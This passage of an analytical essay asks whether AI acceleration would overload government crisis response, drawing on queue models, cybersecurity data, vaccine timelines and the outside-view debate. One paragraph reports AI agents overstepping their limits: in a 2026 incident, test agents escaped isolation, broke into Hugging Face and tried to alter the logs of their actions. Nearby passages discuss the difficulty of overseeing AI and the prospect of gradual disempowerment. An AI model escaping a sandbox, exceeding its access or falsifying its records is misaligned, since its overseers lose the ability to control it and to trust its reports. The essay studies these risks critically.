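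AI credibility scores also affect how people judge news. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,000 participants in which these scores reduced partisan bias in judging political news and had more influence than likes and shares. The scores help only when they are right, since a wrong score could be just as influential.

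Chatbots may have become better at challenging false claims. In 2025 NewsGuard found false information in 35% of chatbots' answers on news topics, up from 18% a year earlier, partly because they had stopped refusing to answer (Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025)). In July 2026, only 12 of the 180 answers in NPR's test left the falsehood entirely unchallenged. Search engines failed more often. In 18 of 120 searches, the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The 2025 and 2026 tests used different questions and scoring, so they don't give an exact rate of improvement. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found several chatbots still repeating false claims after it had published corrections.

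A campaign that puts warning labels on fakes could also make people doubt true reports. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people thought content was less accurate when it carried an AI label. It also cites experiments in which labelling one text as misinformation reduced trust in unrelated information.

### Faster pressure or slower reactions

AI could give leaders less time to decide by helping claims and demands for a response spread sooner. The telegraph did this when it let the public form an opinion while ministers were still deciding. In a small example from May 2023, an AI-made picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* describes a brief public panic and a momentary fall in Dow futures, bets on American share prices, before officials said that nothing had happened.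 The measurable reaction came from traders rather than voters, and the quick denial limited the harm.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results make it plausible that public pressure could build faster, since nine minutes was enough to change people's answers. They don't show that those people would then have demanded anything from a government. The surge in complaints and lawsuits shows that AI can help people pursue grievances they already have, but nobody has measured this effect during an international crisis.

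Distrust could instead make the public slower to react. The most direct evidence comes from the bombing of Iran in June 2025. Alimardani and Rigot report that many Iranians assumed the government was inventing or exaggerating the death toll until they saw the damage themselves. Residents of Tehran also distrusted Israel's warnings to evacuate, some of which were vague or arrived at night during an internet blackout. AI-made emergency alerts and forged official messages circulated alongside real ones.

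Iranians' distrust had more to do with decades of official lies and good reason to suspect an enemy's warnings than with AI. Trust is also low elsewhere, though less so. In the 2026 survey, 37% of people trusted most news most of the time, and trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets (University of Oxford). That decline began before AI-made video became convincing.

Still, fakes can make distrust reasonable even if official warnings are as accurate as ever. Suppose a city's residents receive nine genuine alerts for every fake, so an alert has a 90% chance of being real. If AI lets forgers send ten fakes for every nine genuine alerts, and residents can't tell them apart, that chance falls to 47%. Some people who would have left at the first alert will now wait for a neighbour or a siren to confirm it.

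The evidence for slower reactions is stronger for now, because it includes people who hesitated in real danger, while most of the evidence for faster pressure is about how far material spread. But both could happen in the same crisis. Angry supporters might demand retaliation for an attack that never happened, while residents of a threatened city ignore a real order to leave. Leaders would then have less time to decide, and people would take longer to act on the decision.

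The effect of a claim would depend largely on how quickly someone trusted could check it. Anyone near the Pentagon could see that it was not on fire. But experts might take days to rule out a report that an AI system had escaped a company's control, or that a laboratory had made a new pathogen. In the 31-hour version of the missile crisis, leaders would have had to act before the experts finished.

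## Does overload ease or worsen when events and responses both speed up?

If AI made issues arrive ten times as fast and let responders work ten times as fast, the number of open issues would stay the same and each would take a tenth of the time. Overload would worsen if one part of the response kept its old speed, and a simple queue model shows that even a small part can be enough.

### A queue of issues

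Imagine a crisis office that receives four issues a week on average and can finish five. It seems to have capacity to spare. But issues arrive at random and some take longer than others, so the office is idle on some days and falls behind on others, and it can't store up its idle hours. As before, *D* is the number of issues that arrive and *C* is the number the office can handle, now counted per week. The standard results for a queue of this kind are:

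```
average number of open issues     = D / (C − D)
average weeks to finish an issue  = 1 / (C − D)
```

If four issues arrive each week and the office can handle five, then on average it has four open issues and takes a week to finish each one after it arrives. Work on the issue takes up only a fifth of that week, and the rest is spent waiting behind other issues.

| Arrivals per week | Capacity per week | Average open issues | Average time to finish |
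|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 week |
| 4.8 | 5 | 24 | 5 weeks |
| 40 | 5 | Grows by 35 a week | Grows without limit |
| 40 | 41 | 40 | 1 week |
| 40 | 45 | 8 | 0.2 weeks |
| 40 | 50 | 4 | 0.1 weeks |

If arrivals rise tenfold and capacity doesn't, as in the compressed century, the office has about 1,800 open issues after a year. If capacity also rises tenfold, the backlog is four, the same as before the speedup.

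An office's backlog can grow sharply well before arrivals exceed its capacity. When arrivals rise by a fifth, from 4 to 4.8 issues a week, the office can still finish more than it receives, but its average backlog grows from 4 issues to 24. Even a mild acceleration would therefore strain a government that normally runs close to its limit.

The office started with some slack, so any increase in capacity above eight times, rather than the full ten, is enough to stop the backlog from growing endlessly. At 8.2 times the original capacity, an issue takes a week, as it did originally. Whether a week is still good enough depends on how fast the issue gets worse while it waits. A border dispute may be able to wait a week if the other government also has to consult its ministers, but a spreading computer virus can't.

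For the same reason, overload could ease. If arrivals and capacity both rise tenfold while opponents still think at human speed, the office replies to them ten times sooner.

### How small the human step has to be

The model so far treats an office's work as one thing that AI can speed up. In practice AI may do most of it a hundred times faster and leave the human step as slow as ever. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the equivalent point about computers in 1967, and the formula is now known as *Amdahl's law*:

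```
speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)
```

Here *h* is the human step's share of the original work, and *s* is how many times faster AI does the rest.

An office that can finish five issues in a 40-hour week spends eight hours on each. To keep up with 40 issues, it can spend only one hour on each. Suppose AI does everything except the human step a hundred times faster. If the human step takes 56 minutes, the other seven hours or so of work shrink to about four minutes, for a total of about an hour. The office can therefore keep up only if the human step is below about 11.6% of the original eight hours. Infinitely fast AI would raise that limit to 60 minutes, or 12.5%, which is only about four minutes more per issue.

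| Human step, out of 8 hours | Capacity per week with AI | Open issues when 40 arrive each week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (50%) | 9.9 | Grows by about 30 a week |
| 2 hours (25%) | 19.4 | Grows by about 21 a week |
| 1 hour (12.5%) | 37.4 | Grows by about 3 a week |
| 48 minutes (10%) | 45.9 | About 7 |
| 24 minutes (5%) | 84 | About 1 |

An office slowly falls further behind if its officials need an hour for each decision, but its queue is shorter than it was before AI if they need 24 minutes. A difference of about half an hour per decision therefore determines whether this office's overload worsens or eases.

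Nobody has measured *h* for crisis decisions. It is probably small for a disability claim and large for a naval blockade, since much of what Kennedy's advisers did in October 1962 was argue with one another. AI can also lengthen the human step because someone has to check its output, as officials did in the British office trials.

Hiring more people can speed up the human step. If each decision takes a person two hours, 40 decisions need a little over 80 hours with fast AI, so three people could keep up where one could not. This works for separate issues that officials can divide among themselves, but not for decisions that only a president can make or for issues so closely connected that three people would have to spend their time consulting each other.

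### What the queue leaves out

The formulas assume that issues arrive independently, but a single cause could make them arrive in bunches. If the office still received four issues a week on average, but always four at once, the average backlog would be 10 instead of 4. If issues instead arrived at even intervals and each took exactly a day, none would have to wait.

The model also assumes a single queue that nobody sorts, which is the main way it is too pessimistic. A real office would take the most dangerous issue first and might never reach the trivial ones. If only three of the 40 weekly issues mattered and officials could tell which, even the original office could handle those three, and the backlog would do little harm despite its size.

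The model understates the risk of overload when crises cause other crises. Suppose that each open issue produces a new one every ten weeks on average, as a neglected border clash might produce a refugee emergency. Once the original office had more than ten open issues, work would arrive faster than the office could finish it, and the office would tend to fall further behind. Even without such effects, an office like this has more than ten open issues about 9% of the time, so it could reach that point through bad luck alone.

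In the model, issues also wait until someone has dealt with them properly, but leaders facing a deadline tend to hurry. An office that needs an hour for a decision and has ten minutes may simply approve the draft. Its backlog would look manageable while its decisions got worse. Similarly, the federal courts closed twice as many cases, but no one knew how carefully judges had read them.

### AI in cyber attack and defence

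Cybersecurity is a good test of the model because AI is already speeding up both sides. Attackers use it to find a way into computer systems, and defenders use it to find and repair software flaws.

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that one public count of known software flaws had reached 97,664 for the year by November 14, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The daily rate was about 2.3 times the previous year's. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck thinks searches with AI account for most of the increase. Anthropic's programme, Glasswing, accounts for only 442 of the flaws, or about 0.5%, so the rest come from many other companies and researchers.

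A newly published flaw is partly good news, because someone has found it and can repair it. Software makers have sped up their repairs. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

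But each organisation that uses the software still has to install the repair. The rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers were known to be using (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Attackers are usually quicker. The security company Rapid7 found in the third quarter of 2026 that most exploitation started within seven days of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The two companies may have studied different flaws, so the exact difference between their figures is unreliable, but a gap between days and months is too large for the samples to explain.

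*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) seems to contradict Rapid7's measurement. It examined 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws and found a median of 272 days from publication to confirmed exploitation, with only about 23% confirmed within a week. The two measurements don't show that attackers have sped up from nine months to a week, because Heaton's data cover many years and officials may confirm an attack long after it began. The catalogue also started only in November 2021, so flaws published long before then automatically have long gaps. Heaton's figures do show that old flaws remain useful to attackers. In 47% of cases, confirmation came more than a year after publication, when organisations had had plenty of time to install a repair.

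Defenders would have a manageable job if they could pick out the flaws that attackers will use. VulnCheck finds that attackers use a steady 1.4% or so of published flaws, which would be about 1,400 of this year's 100,000. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) reports a similar share for flaws found by AI. But both percentages may rise, since Heaton's data suggest that attackers will first use some of the 2026 flaws in 2027 or later. And if the share stays steady while the total doubles, the number of dangerous flaws will double too.

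### Why defenders keep a person in the loop

Chan and colleagues think that cyber risks and defences could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. They add in a note that human processes inside organisations could still slow defenders down. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, gives this problem much more weight in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically*.

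Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises Chismon's argument. An attacker's program can detect whether it has succeeded, because it either gets in or doesn't, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders have no such clear signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad repair can lock out a company's staff or disrupt its business, the same harm they were trying to prevent. So a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

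Attackers have a much smaller human step than defenders, so by Amdahl's law the same AI can speed them up more. For example, if the human step were 1% of an attacker's work and 25% of a defender's (both invented figures), AI that did everything else a hundred times faster would make the attacker about 50 times faster and the defender just under four times faster.

Chismon still suggests that defenders use AI, starting with low-risk tasks such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), is more hopeful and describes how AI could strengthen systems in advance and detect threats sooner. Strengthening a system before an attack is particularly valuable in the queue model because it reduces arrivals. For example, if attackers can't reach a server, responders don't have to make an urgent decision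 about shutting it down.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

When Chismon wrote in September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and researchers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). Attackers were using cheap AI models together with software built to test an organisation's defences (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These programs work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

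Three weeks earlier, the agency had said that experts had not yet seen exploitation of flaws rise in line with their discovery. The two statements are compatible because, according to the agency, none of the weaknesses behind the new attacks were novel. It gave a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs as examples of what AI can find in minutes. An attacker with a forgotten key doesn't need a newly discovered flaw, so defenders could repair software faster than ever and still suffer more break-ins.

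The best count of successful attacks comes from Japan, where companies must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. The regulator received 2,094 reports from April 1 to October 16, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year.

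These are reports, so they may overstate the number of separate attacks, because a single attack on a cloud provider can cause leaks at many of the companies that use it. That makes October a good example of problems arriving together, with many companies having to investigate and warn customers at the same time. Observers think AI helped with many of the attacks, but the regulator's figures don't separate those from the rest. Security experts also said that slow decision-making in Japanese organisations was letting the damage spread (News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*).

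So the early evidence fits an uneven speed-up. AI has made it faster to find flaws, write repairs and carry out attacks, while organisations still take weeks or months to install repairs and approve changes. Chismon's explanation is plausible, but the 87 days alone can't confirm it. Some of that time is surely spent waiting for a technician or a quiet weekend, and some flaws go unrepaired because nobody knows the software is there. AI could help reduce those delays without making decisions for anyone.

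More hopefully, the agency said in its November report that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attackers' programs were, at least for now, noisy and easy to detect. Much of this overload comes from work that organisations could have done in a calm year but didn't.

### Viruses and vaccines

In cybersecurity, a defender can at least copy a repair to a million computers almost for free. Defending against biological threats is harder. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that a virus then copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

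Someone who wanted to cause an outbreak would also have to do slow physical work, which could stop many attempts. But they would have to do it only once, while the defenders' physical work grows with the number of people they need to protect. At 100,000 doses a day, giving ten million people one dose each takes 100 days, however quickly AI designed the vaccine.

Covid-19 shows that designing vaccines faster would do little on its own to make them available sooner. Design took two of the 342 days between the publication of the virus's genome and the authorisation of Moderna's vaccine, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened that period by 0.6%. To make a large difference, AI would have to help with trials, factories and approval. It might choose better trial sites or predict side effects, but it can't make volunteers' immune systems respond sooner.

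Delay also does more harm in an outbreak than in the simple queue, where an issue gets no worse while it waits. If cases double every week, a ten-week delay means about a thousand times as many cases, unless people change their behaviour or the virus runs out of people to infect.

Defences prepared in advance avoid most of these delays. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments fund better medical countermeasures against AI-enabled biological threats. A stockpile of good masks, for instance, needs no design or trial when an outbreak begins. Good cybersecurity practice has the same advantage, but a stockpile costs much more and can expire before anyone uses it.

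### When help arrives late

The queue formulas describe an office that has settled into a new routine. They leave out the period when demand has risen but the tools to meet it haven't arrived, and that period can do lasting damage.

Suppose arrivals in the crisis office jump from 4 to 40 a week, and AI raises the office's capacity from 5 to 50 a week ten weeks later. By then the office has a backlog of about 350 issues. It can now finish ten more a week than it receives, so it needs another 35 weeks to clear the backlog. If capacity rises only to 45, it needs 70 weeks. In both cases AI raises capacity above demand, but the office still spends most of a year or more catching up. If the tools had arrived ten weeks before the jump, no backlog would have formed.

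Some harm can't be undone, even if responses later catch up with events. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI models that can help with biology arriving before adequate safeguards against their misuse. If someone misused such a model to release a virus, safeguards introduced afterward couldn't recall it.

Governments find it hard to fund early help. An office that could handle 50 issues a week but received only four would be idle 92% of the time. Few finance ministries would pay for that for long, and the office might well lose its budget just before the extra capacity was needed.

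Defenders have tended to benefit from new hacking tools somewhat late, but not disastrously so. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes the worry in the 2000s when easy-to-use hacking programs became widely available. Attackers used them, but serious defenders soon used them to test their own systems, and the two sides reached a new balance. The commentary predicts that AI will follow the same course, after a period in which some organisations are exposed before they can respond.

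That is a reasonable forecast for one wave of tools, but in an intelligence explosion, a new wave might come before defenders had adjusted to the last. If each wave exposed organisations for six months, they would be exposed an eighth of the time if a new wave came every four years, and all the time if one came every five months.

The events of autumn 2026 complicate the question of who got AI first. By the summer, before attacks rose markedly, software makers were using AI to repair flaws at a record rate. This early help reached the people who write repairs but not those who install them. Similarly, a country could have an excellent AI system for designing vaccines years before an outbreak and be no better at vaccinating people.

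Some preparations have to come early because they will be impossible later. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives. Countries have a reason to sign such an agreement while none knows who will be ahead. Once one country has a large lead, it has much less reason to sign, and even the most intelligent adviser cannot restore the earlier uncertainty.

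### Letting AI decide

If human decision-making holds responders back, they could let AI systems decide instead. A person who spends two hours on each decision can make 20 in a 40-hour week. If 40 issues arrive that week, half must wait or go to another person or an AI system.

Waiting is often a bad decision. If an attacker is copying a hospital's records, a program that disconnects the affected computer within a second may prevent far more harm than a manager who reaches the right answer an hour later. Exchanges let automatic rules pause trading for the same reason. Keeping a person in charge may also help less than it seems to. When an AI is better than people at a task, people working with it often do worse than the AI alone, and an official who approves 200 recommendations a day without reading them has very little control over what gets done.

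Governments can delegate some actions to AI and not others. The NCSC suggests judging each automated action by how far it reaches, how severe its effects are, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is, and whether someone can reverse it. By those tests, it is easy to accept AI blocking a suspicious login, which at worst annoys an employee, but not AI shutting down a power station. The agency is building Cyber Shield, a system meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks, although Chismon says making autonomous defence safe enough remains an unsolved problem.

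AI agents can also do things nobody delegated to them. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation. Instead, they communicated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They then tried to alter the records of their actions. An office that relied on such records to supervise its AI would have been misled. Chan and colleagues say that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee, and that nobody yet knows how to use AI to oversee other AI reliably.

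They also worry that people would misuse obedient AI. Today, a leader who wants to seize power needs many officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI carries out important state functions, the leader needs fewer of them. Relying on people is slow partly because they can object, so replacing them with AI also removes a protection.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the broader objection that people could become unable to change course even if no rebellious AI or ambitious leader takes power from them. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may be sensible, and anyone who refuses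 to make it may lose to a competitor who doesn't. These losses of influence also reinforce one another, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to shape laws.

An acceleration could reduce people's influence without anyone deciding to reduce it. If an official decides 20 issues a week, she decides half of those in her queue when 40 arrive each week, 5% when 400 arrive and 0.5% when 4,000 arrive. Her share falls even though she works as hard as ever and nobody overrules her.

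Her influence doesn't have to shrink as fast as her share of the decisions. If she spends her 20 decisions on the rules that AI must follow in the other 3,980, she may have more control than when she decided cases one by one. Presidents already govern this way, personally deciding a tiny fraction of what their governments do. But someone has to pick the 20 issues that matter, and a person who can't read all 4,000 will need AI for that too.

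She could check the AI by reviewing a random sample of its decisions. Suppose 1% of them are badly wrong, and she spends half of each week reviewing ten. She has about a 10% chance of finding a bad one in the first week and a 63% chance within ten weeks. That might be good enough for low-stakes decisions such as parking permits. But if events were moving ten times faster, ten weeks would bring as much change as two years do now, and the AI would have made about 40,000 decisions before she had a 63% chance of finding a bad one.

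Kulveit and colleagues' objection has less force against delegation that is brief and easy to reverse. A hospital that lets software disconnect computers during one attack can take that power back the next morning, and its staff still know how to run the network. In an intelligence explosion, each emergency might begin before the last had ended, leaving the office no chance to take decisions back for years. By then it might have let go the people who could take them back.

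## Which findings from past crises still deserve weight?

A finding from past crises deserves weight if its cause will still be present. Overloaded offices missed warnings partly because nobody had time to read everything, and leaders in July 1914 saw few options partly because they were under stress. AI can do much of the reading, but a president who fears a war will still be under stress. The table sorts the main findings by cause.

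| Cause | Examples from the record | Effect of AI on the cause | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of a human mind | Leaders fixed on immediate consequences and saw few options | Leaves it in place while a person decides | Leaders approve advice without checking it |
| Working of an advisory group | Groupthink, and ministers who couldn't see each other's information | Makes dissent cheaper, leaves rivalry in place | Several advisers repeat one model's mistake |
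| Capacity of an organisation | More information than offices could absorb | Weakens it a great deal | More incoming work, fewer people who can work without AI |
| Legal and political procedure | Notice periods, election dates, opposition in Congress | Leaves it in place until lawmakers act | Companies move faster than the rules for them |
| Physical production | Months of vaccine trials and manufacturing | Leaves most of it in place at first | Threats arrive faster than factories can respond |

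### How much weight each cause gives a finding

Findings about fear, haste and exhaustion deserve the most weight, as long as a person still makes the decisions during the crisis. If leaders instead write rules in advance, as the exchange behind the five-second trading pause did, the outcome depends less on their fear during the crisis and more on their foresight. AI could also change how much stress a leader feels, since good briefings might calm a president and a stream of urgent warnings might alarm one.

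Jost's finding that leaders miscalculate more when advisers can't check each other's information also deserves a lot of weight. Leaders often restrict access because they fear rivals, and they will still have rivals during an intelligence explosion. Findings about how advisers look after one another deserve less weight. With AI assistants, the two Kennedy advisers who became passive in 1962 could have kept sending in fluent papers every morning, and the others might not have noticed the change in them.

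The findings about organisations deserve the least weight, because AI directly relieves the shortage of people to search, read and draft. An office that can redraft a contingency plan in minutes has less reason to apply the old one mechanically. But some delay comes from disagreement. Snyder points out that before a National Security Council meeting, staff have to coordinate positions with the State, Defense and Treasury departments and the intelligence agencies. AI can draft a compromise, but the secretary of defence can still reject it.

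Politics also limited what presidents did about crises. Snyder found that they raised about 0.2 more crisis topics per Council meeting when their own party controlled both houses of Congress, or 0.4 more after he adjusted for war, the economy and other conditions. That is a large difference, since the average meeting had fewer than 0.3 crisis topics. His explanation is that presidents have more to lose politically by acting when they face opposition in Congress. AI staff would not change which party is in the majority. But procedures can change suddenly. If an overwhelmed legislature shortened a notice period from 15 days to one, past delays would become a poor guide to future ones.

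Records of how long people took to run trials, build factories and deliver doses deserve a lot of weight early in an intelligence explosion and less later. AI can't do physical work until someone has built the robots, which is itself physical production.

### Would crises still crowd out other business?

Crises crowd other topics out of National Security Council meetings for several reasons, so this effect is a good test case. Suppose AI made staff work nearly free but the president's day stayed the same length.

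Snyder suggests several reasons why a crisis pushes other topics off the agenda. Preparing a topic takes staff time. Acting on it can use up political capital, such as through concessions to opponents in Congress. Topics that aren't crises are also easier to postpone or delegate, since a long-running negotiation, unlike a blockade, can usually wait. Even if staff time were unlimited, the other reasons would remain.

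The president's hours were not a rigid limit in the past. It took about two crisis topics to push one other topic off the agenda, whereas if agendas had had a fixed number of places, each crisis topic would have pushed out one. Presidents also had some choice over how many topics to cover. Truman averaged 3.9 per meeting and Nixon 1.1, and presidents could have met more often.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what might happen without the staff shortage. A president gives each meeting two hours. An ordinary topic takes 30 minutes to discuss and a crisis takes 60. The staff can prepare three ordinary topics, or two ordinary topics and a crisis.

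| | Ordinary topics without a crisis | Ordinary topics with a crisis | Crowded out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce staff work | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free staff work | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Free staff work, and briefings that halve every discussion | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Staff work used to limit the agenda in quiet times. Once it is free, only the president's hours do, so he can discuss four topics instead of three. During a crisis, he still discusses two ordinary topics. The crisis therefore crowds out two topics instead of one, but he is no worse off than before. Briefings that shorten the discussion help more than free staff work does. Without them, a second crisis would fill the rest of the meeting.

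Crowding-out would probably persist, but the historical figure of 0.6 topics per meeting would not apply, and the new figure could be higher or lower. The harm would depend on what happened to the displaced topics. A deputy with a complete set of papers might handle a topic better than a tired president with ten minutes. But the papers might also go unread for months because nothing forced anyone to open them.

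If scarce staff work caused most of the crowding-out, presidents with larger Council staffs should have had less of it. Historians could test this, but Snyder's published model doesn't, because it estimates a single effect for all nine presidents. His results held when he controlled for who was national security adviser, which makes it less likely that one or two unusual advisers produced the pattern.

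### The dispute over the outside view

Sorting findings by cause assumes that enough of the old causes will still operate during an intelligence explosion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that past cases are a poor guide to such an event, and the economist Robin Hanson has been his main opponent. Their best-known exchange took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*).

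They disagree about the *outside view*, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out and ignoring the details of the new one. It works well for predicting when students will finish their homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before. They told researchers that they had finished similar work in the past one day before the deadline, so they would have predicted more accurately by relying on that experience instead of their plans.

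A forecaster who relies on history doesn't have to expect slow change. Hanson applied the method to the whole history of growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He concluded that the next kind of growth might double the economy in weeks.

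The exact doubling time depends on the size of the jump assumed. Yudkowsky gives Hanson's estimate as one to two weeks. But the three earlier jumps made growth about 150, 270 and 60 times faster, and another jump of one of those sizes would give a doubling time of 3 to 14 weeks.

Yudkowsky (2005) objected in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that the outside view needs past cases that are almost interchangeable, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he called the result "reference class tennis". One commenter had grouped the intelligence explosion with prophecies of a new world, which have supposedly never come true, while Hanson grouped it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggest an enormous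 break with the past. Each class gives a different forecast, and the past cases can't show which class is right.

The lesson someone draws from past crises also depends on which ones they choose. They could compare an AI emergency with the nuclear confrontations since 1945, none of which led to nuclear war, or with great-power crises in a period of new technology, perhaps starting from July 1914, which led to world war.

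Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes, even if that gives only rough predictions. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, they would work twice as fast after the first doubling and finish the next doubling in nine months. Someone who extended the old trend would miss this, because the trend depended on engineers who didn't speed up.

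Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. He saw the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum and thought the important question was how well grounded a forecaster's concepts were. He wanted Yudkowsky to examine the track record of concepts such as "self-improving". This is fair because causal stories about things nobody has seen are easy to invent and hard to check.

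Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they hold different views of history and technological change. One of their examples shows that people were already extrapolating trends in the early 1900s, when the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal output to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

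Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, later complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the term "outside view" had come to cover too much. He had heard people use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction, among other methods. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a class of similar cases. Forecasting from such classes had earned a good reputation, and he argued that the shared name gave the other methods credit for it. Kokotajlo advised people to drop the term and name the method they were using. One reviewer thought this went too far, since people also misuse words like "truth" and nobody gives those up. Kokotajlo agreed that a milder version would be sensible but stood by his original advice.

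He distinguishes a reference class, which needs many closely similar cases, from an analogy, which can rest on one or two loosely similar ones. The 1,010 Council meetings are a reasonable reference class for an ordinary meeting of a similar council. The crises of July 1914 and October 1962 are analogies, even when researchers count every telegram.

Yudkowsky's argument is a strong one against applying rates from past crises, such as how often overloaded governments make bad decisions. It is weaker against findings whose causes are known, because reasoning about causes still draws on some historical evidence. For example, self-improving AI could change how everything reaches a president's desk, but a frightened president might still read it the way frightened leaders did in past crises. The argument applies fully only to decisions that people no longer make.

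### If AI spreads slowly

Another objection is that institutions will have time to adapt, so evidence from past crises will go out of date only gradually. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly. Benefits and harms come when people use AI, and many steps separate invention from use. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan) divides these steps into new methods, useful products, early use, and adaptation by society. A language model is a method, a code editor built on it is a product, and people writing simple apps with the editor are early users.

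Each step has its own speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They don't think self-improving AI would overcome such limits, because the limits lie outside the AI.

If the crises arrived over decades instead of a few years, the historical record would be more useful, because when each new crisis came, governments would still resemble the ones historians have studied.

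Events have since tested two of their views. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. By the summer of 2026 the best bots had matched a team of professionals, so the prediction barely holds. They also thought AI research was nowhere close to self-improvement, but AI has since taken over a growing share of Anthropic's research. Their argument about slow effects doesn't depend on the second view, but AI's growing role in research is now a harder test of it.

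*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) replies that the boldest adopters will set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a hospital tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases as an example of why people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project answers that doctors didn't wait for hospitals to buy better tools. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most in the project's forecasts, and it cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It accepts that industry faces more barriers, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories.

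Frequent use doesn't prove that an institution has adapted, as the British officials who used chatbots for email showed. But the reply is right about a serious gap in the case for slow change. One bold adopter can start a crisis, while the response may have to wait for the most cautious office involved. Attackers already exploit many software flaws long before most organisations have installed the fixes. Slow adoption gives a government more time only if it also slows the people and companies causing the crises. If it slows only the government, the old findings about overload may still describe its offices well, even though the load is unlike anything in the record.

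### History as a bound

A cautious forecaster could use history to make only conditional claims. For example, if a frightened person must still choose before a deadline, that person will probably focus on immediate consequences. If AI takes over the choice, the prediction no longer applies, so it can't mislead anyone. But someone still has to estimate how likely the condition is, and a claim with six conditions may never apply.

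Past crises can also disprove sweeping claims. The Cuban missile crisis shows that mortal danger doesn't always make leaders think simplistically, and that will remain true however AI develops.

Using past crises to set a limit on how well or badly governments will cope requires stronger assumptions. An optimist might treat past overload as a worst case because governments with AI will do at least as well as governments without it. This assumes that AI never makes responders worse. A pessimist might treat past overload as a best case because governments will face more crises with the same human limits, which assumes that AI never makes responders better.

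Governments may make bad decisions more or less often in an intelligence explosion than they did in past crises. Suppose, to use invented figures, that overloaded governments used to make bad decisions 30% of the time, with 12 percentage points due to late or unread information and 18 to fear, haste and rivalry. If AI cuts the 12 points to 2, leaves the 18 unchanged, and adds *n* points of new mistakes, such as approving flawed advice unread, the new rate is 20 + *n* percent. That is lower than the old rate if *n* is below 10 and higher if *n* is above 10.

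Experiments on AI assistance have had mixed results. Flawed AI recommendations lowered the accuracy of the doctors in Pakistan by 14 percentage points, and if *n* were that large, the total would be 34%. But the researchers had introduced those flaws deliberately, and a more reliable AI would do less damage. Law students reviewing default judgments became more accurate with AI, so *n* may be close to zero for some tasks.

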